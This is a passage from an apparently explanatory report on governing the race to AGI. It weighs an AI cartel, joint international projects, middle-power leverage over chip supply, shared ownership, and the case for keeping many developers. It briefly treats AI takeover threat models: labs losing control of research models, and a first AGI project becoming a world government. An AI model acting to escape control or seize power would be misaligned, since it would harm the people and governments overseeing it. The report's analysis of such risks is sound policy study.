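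The proposal draws on cases in which companies accepted limits out of self-interest. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers insist on it. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, relies on the customs agencies of 86 countries to do work that companies could not do themselves. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could offer similar rewards.

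These cases involve physical goods that inspectors can stop at a border, but a copy of an AI model can cross one in seconds. Vaynman and Volpe also list three conditions a cartel would need to keep cheating from being too tempting. Members must be unable to keep a secret advantage for long, the advantage from cheating must be limited, and the first to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. Many people who fear an AI race doubt that the last condition would hold. The first is uncertain too, since companies can hold back their best models for months.

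The cartel would also do little about the danger studied in most models of AI races, because a civilian laboratory could follow every rule about military AI and still lose control of its research model.

### Joint projects, middle powers and shared ownership

Several governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project, though Forethought calls most of the work unfinished and does not plan to continue it. One of its models is Intelsat, the organisation governments set up in 1964 to share ownership of communications satellites. The comparison treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a scientific experiment.

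A joint project could replace several national ones and give smaller countries a vote. Mueller suggests that even a joint project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would moderate it. But a joint project has many of the same drawbacks as a national one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. More members would make it harder for one country to misuse the project, but also harder to keep secrets and make quick decisions.

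Middle powers, which have some wealth and technology but no AI contender of their own, could pressure the leaders. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. If each country's supply is indispensable, any one of these governments could slow the leaders without the others' agreement.

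So far this power has mostly served the United States. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and would risk a great deal by cutting off American companies. Stopping supplies would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, which have had to learn to manage with fewer advanced chips, so it might move the two countries toward a near-tie.

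*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would keep AGI development in companies but encourage people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. Governments would set the safety rules, companies would have stronger internal controls, and investors' shares would be better protected from seizure.

Wide ownership would make losing less bad, much as a promise to share profits does in the 2013 race model. If it lowered enmity from 1 to 0.7 in that model, the risk of disaster would fall from 67 to 56 per cent with five fully informed teams and a capability range of 2. But dividends would probably do little to reassure a government that fears military domination, and the company's home government could seize the shares in a crisis.

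### The case for keeping many contenders

The arguments for having fewer contenders rely mostly on theoretical models, while those for keeping many rely more on experience, although little of it concerns technology this dangerous. Forethought argues that having several developers spreads power more widely, gives more people access to advanced AI and allows competition on safety as well as speed. For instance, companies may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, or look for faults in rivals' systems.

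Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators was a small example of competition on safety. Such competition works best when customers or governments can tell which systems are safer, but they often can't. Promising outside evaluators is also easier than slowing down.

Several developers can also try different ways of keeping AI under control. If each of five has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. The chance is lower if the developers tend to make the same mistakes. One large project might try several methods too, but its managers could abandon the right one early. However, one developer's success protects people only if the others adopt its method before they build dangerous systems.

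Having several suppliers can also help in an emergency, as it did when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after the July attack.

Another argument for waiting is that a merger is easier to carry out than to undo. A government that leaves several developers separate can still combine them if the danger becomes clear, as the United States did when it brought its wartime atomic research under the Army. Breaking up a single project would be much harder once its leaders controlled the most capable AI in the world. But the government would have to notice the danger in time, and it might have only weeks to act if the leading developers were weeks apart.
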